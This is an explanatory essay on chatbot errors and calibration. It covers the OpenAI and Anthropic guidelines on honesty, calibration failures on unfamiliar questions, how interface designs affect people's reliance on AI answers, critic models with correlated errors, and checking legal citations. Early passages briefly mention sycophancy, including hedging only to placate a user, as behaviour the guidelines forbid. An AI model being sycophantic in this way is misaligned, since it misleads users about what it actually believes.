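OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior". In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic's document plays "a crucial role" in training.

The Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes and also tells models to express uncertainty. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules as of February 2025, and this one is only a guideline, the kind of rule that context can override most easily. "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" rank higher. The Spec also lets a model push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests.

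Anthropic's constitution makes calibration part of honesty. *Model Integrity and Character* quotes its requirements that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true" and tries to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes the reason given, which is that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust them. An online summary, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, adds that Claude should not show "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone. So Claude can also break Anthropic's rules by adding a hedge only because a user objected.

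These aims are sensible, but they leave the difficult trade-offs open. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, call the company's ranking vague. It puts a wrong answer below no answer but doesn't specify how many right answers a model should withhold to avoid one wrong one. A threshold does specify this. The guidelines also don't guarantee the behaviour. Both companies' models had high guessing rates in Artificial Analysis's tests, although some of those guesses may have been hedged.

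A model trained not to give in to users should still accept valid corrections. Ma and colleagues found that training a model to keep its right answers under pressure could make it reject them. In principle, calibration would prevent this, because a calibrated model would lower its confidence when a user offered good evidence but not when the user merely insisted. But the training methods described above mostly reward a model's first answer, so they don't ensure that it will respond well to a challenge.

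### Unfamiliar questions and confident misconceptions

Calibration learned on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the calibration error rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.21 on unfamiliar ones, and they concede that the error on unfamiliar questions is often still high. If an overconfident model had an error of 0.21, the answers it gave with 80% confidence would be right about 59% of the time. A user who had learned to trust the percentages on familiar subjects would have no warning that they were less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

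Moon found that the external filter can lose all its benefit when it is applied to a different dataset from the one used to set it up. When set up on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the filter let through too many answers on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. At a threshold of 0.75, it scored worse than always abstaining. When set up on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious, which did less harm.

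Calibration training can also help on subjects it didn't cover. Band and colleagues trained their model only on trivia, but it was also better calibrated than the comparison models on biomedical questions and biographies. Damani's model made errors on unfamiliar questions but was still much better calibrated than one trained in the ordinary way. A developer can reasonably expect some of the benefit to carry over, but would have to test each new subject to find out how much.

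Errors that a model is internally sure of are harder to deal with. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer isn't always a random guess, because models also reproduce common human misconceptions. Suppose a model is 95% sure of one. At a threshold of 0.75, its expected score for answering is, by its own estimate, $0.95 - 0.05 \times 3 = 0.80$, so the penalty gives it no reason to abstain. Asking it twice won't help if it repeats the misconception both times. Even a model that accurately reported its internal confidence would state the error confidently and defend it when questioned.

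Training can still correct some of these errors. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested their trivia-trained Mistral model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of myths and misconceptions. The truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while the informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Apparently the model had not been highly confident in many of its false answers. The scoring model still judged a large share of the answers untruthful.

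Even a well-placed hedge can mislead if the right answer is not among the possibilities the model offers. In one example from Band and colleagues, their model wrote a short biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One car designer. It expressed doubt about several details, including whether Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so a reader who took that doubt seriously would have been weighing two wrong answers.

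## Changing the interface and the way people check

Even a perfectly calibrated chatbot is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and its wording can't show which ones. Many researchers therefore want to change what people see beside an answer and how they check it. In the formula for false beliefs, $e \times (a + (1-a) \times d)$, most of these changes aim to lower $a$, the share of errors people accept unquestioned, or $d$, the share of questioned errors they end up accepting, without changing the error rate $e$.

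### Links to sources

A link lets people check an answer without relying on the chatbot's word. The best evidence on links comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 Americans eight hard two-choice questions, each with an answer from a fictitious AI that was wrong half the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
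|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Three links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Links lowered $a$ by ten points when the answer had no explanation and by about six when it had one, and people accepted no fewer right answers. Adding an explanation to the links led people to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones. By these figures, links alone produce more correct judgements than links with an explanation only if the AI is wrong more than about 43% of the time.

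Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When people opened a link, they spent about two minutes on the question instead of one, and still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% when they ignored the links. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, so this was a favourable test. Some participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which is a poor reason to believe it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six models, when told to cite their sources, did so in 85% to 98% of their answers about the news, but that citing sources was not associated with accuracy.

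People seem to check less than they say they do. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked the browsers of 199 people who answered six questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. The browser recorded a visit to an ordinary web page on every question for 82 people and on no question for 63. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Checking seems to have been more a personal habit than a response to suspicious answers.

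In the same experiment, people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot used emojis and a friendly tone, so a company might lower $a$ simply by making the chatbot less friendly.

Developers can also make sources easier to read. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, although those references got the most attention. By contrast, when Warren, Shklovski and colleagues put documents one click away in the same window, most people opened all of them. Some users Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the exact passage behind a claim so that they wouldn't have to search through a long page.

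### Marked passages and repeated answers

A chatbot could highlight the parts of an answer it is least sure of, to show people where to look. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested this with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, half of which the AI had answered wrongly. Shading the uncertain words red increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, so the shading raised $a$. Perhaps the unshaded words looked as if someone had checked them.

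Another group saw a diagram with an uncertainty score for each step of the argument. They opened fewer links and searched the web less than people who saw no scores. Neither format made people more accurate. The model generated the scores itself, and they were often too low on wrong answers, so better scores might have helped more.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and show where the answers disagree, since invented details tend to vary. People do respond to contradictions they notice. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, participants accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't, although only three explanations contained contradictions.

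Contradictions between separate answers are harder to use. In interviews for *RELIC* (2023), people found it difficult to compare several versions of a text, and some still trusted the model as long as most versions agreed. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found that showing several answers had no significant effect on how trustworthy people thought the system was. Some participants took disagreement as a sign of broad knowledge. A program could compare the answers for them, but it would miss any error the model repeats every time.

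### Answering before the chatbot does

Some designs make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Any disagreement is then obvious and gives them a reason to check, which should lower $a$. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which measures of this kind reduced automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed to reduce the AI's influence.

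Committing to an answer first is not enough by itself. In Danry's experiment with headlines and Sah's with photographs, everyone gave their own answer first, and wrong advice still changed their answers a lot. The method also takes extra time on every question, including those the chatbot gets right. It offers little help to someone who has no idea of the answer, such as a lawyer asking for a case on an unfamiliar point.

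People in that position can still question the answer's assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. The design that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. The experiment didn't test factual answers, so the result may not apply to them.

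### Learning the chatbot's record

If people find out how often a chatbot has been right, they can adjust how much they trust it. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the correct answer after each round, and within a few rounds they relied less on inaccurate models and more on accurate ones. Outside experiments, people may get this feedback late or never. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may not know for years whether it was good.

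Feedback changes how much people trust a chatbot in general, but it doesn't tell them which of its next answers is wrong. It lowers $a$ for a bad chatbot but should raise $a$ for a good one, because people learn that checking is usually a waste of time. Checking less may be sensible, but it leaves them more exposed to the errors that remain.

A single result can also change people's trust too much. Warren and colleagues told participants whether the one answer they had seen was right. Among those who had seen a confidence rating, trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale after a wrong answer and rose by less than half a point after a right one. A running score of the machine's accuracy on each topic would be a fairer guide than its last mistake, but someone has to check the answers first.

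### Outside checks and critic models

According to Walsh, the researchers who studied the Boston consultants want companies to have employees check facts outside the chat and ask for neutral, academic answers, and to train them to recognise persuasive tactics. The researchers also recommend "judge agents", which are language models that criticise other models' output.

Walsh reports no tests of these recommendations, but other experiments are relevant to some. Asking for a neutral tone may achieve little, since Wu and colleagues found that plain statements persuaded people at least as well as emphatic ones. Checking outside the chat has a better rationale because it replaces the chatbot's defence of its answer with another source. $d$ then depends on how often that source makes the same mistake.

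Checking a chatbot's answer with a web search can often lead someone back to the same error. Yazan and colleagues took their chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. People who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were not detectably more accurate. Those who consulted other AI tools were more accurate when the chatbot was right, but not detectably so when it was wrong. These findings are correlations, and the researchers chose the questions to be confusing.

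A critic model can lower $e$ by blocking a wrong answer before anyone sees it, or lower $a$ by showing an objection beside it. It also raises false alarms. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and its critic flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Per 1,000 answers, the critic will flag 30 wrong answers and 95 right ones.

The critic may also share the chatbot's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. Models used as judges overrated weaker models because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. They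 also underrated stronger models by marking some correct answers wrong.

Adding more critics helps less than one might expect. If $n$ critics are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, they are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent critics. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.44 among six leading models that judged pairs of answers, which makes the six worth about 1.9. Choosing critics from different companies hardly helped. Pairing a leading model with a freely downloadable one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the downloadable models were less accurate.

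Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A critic is more useful if it has evidence the first model lacked, such as the outside fact-checks that helped the model judges in Zhu's study.

### Checking a legal citation

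*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited in their written answers were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or did not exist.

Suppose a lawyer gets a citation from such a chatbot, with a 50% chance of being right, and wants to check it. Let $r$ be the chance that the check confirms a right citation and $w$ the chance that it confirms a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, if the check confirms the citation, then

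$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confirmed}) = \frac{r}{r + w}.$$

The table compares three checks, with a second version of the second chatbot for contrast. The values of $r$ and $w$ are invented.

| Check | $r$ | $w$ | Chance the citation is right, once confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Asking a second chatbot that shares the first one's errors | 80% | 48% | 63% |
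| Asking a second chatbot with independent errors | 50% | 1% | 98% |
| Searching the court database | 98% | 1% | 99% |

Asking the same chatbot again whether a citation is correct adds almost no evidence, because it answers yes nearly as often when the citation is wrong as when it is right. Each further yes adds even less, because it comes from the same model, with the earlier answers included in its input.

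The lawyer asks the second chatbot for the leading case on the point, without showing it the first answer, and sees whether the two match. Suppose this chatbot comes in two versions, each right half the time. When the original chatbot is wrong, the first version is also wrong 80% of the time. When both are wrong, they name the same wrong case 60% of the time, the rate Kim, Garg and colleagues found in their tests. That gives $w = 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. The second version makes unrelated mistakes, which match the original's only 2% of the time, so $w = 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$. A match with the first version raises the lawyer's confidence by 13 points, compared with 48 points for the equally accurate second version.

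Real chatbots probably fall somewhere between the two. An invented case can have almost any name and page number, so two chatbots are less likely to invent the same one than to pick the same wrong option in a test. But they may well agree on a wrong rule of law. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues found that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). Yet at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

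The database works because its entries don't depend on any chatbot's output. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance that the citation is right to about 2%. The lawyer must then accept that result, unlike Steven Schwartz, who told himself that Varghese might be unpublished. The lawyer also has to search the court records directly instead of asking an AI assistant attached to them. Manrique and colleagues cite earlier tests in which two such assistants, from Lexis and Westlaw, answered between 17% and 33% of questions incorrectly. Finding the case proves only that it exists, so the lawyer still has to read it to see whether it supports the argument.

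Even an excellent check does little if people seldom use it. Suppose lawyers receive 1,000 of these citations, 500 of them wrong, and question only 30% of the wrong ones, accepting the other 350 unchecked. If they ask the same chatbot about the 150 they question, they will believe about 478 wrong citations in total, compared with about 352 if they use the database. If they look up every citation in the database, they will believe about five. A program that looked up every citation automatically would therefore help far more than teaching lawyers to check only the citations that look suspicious.
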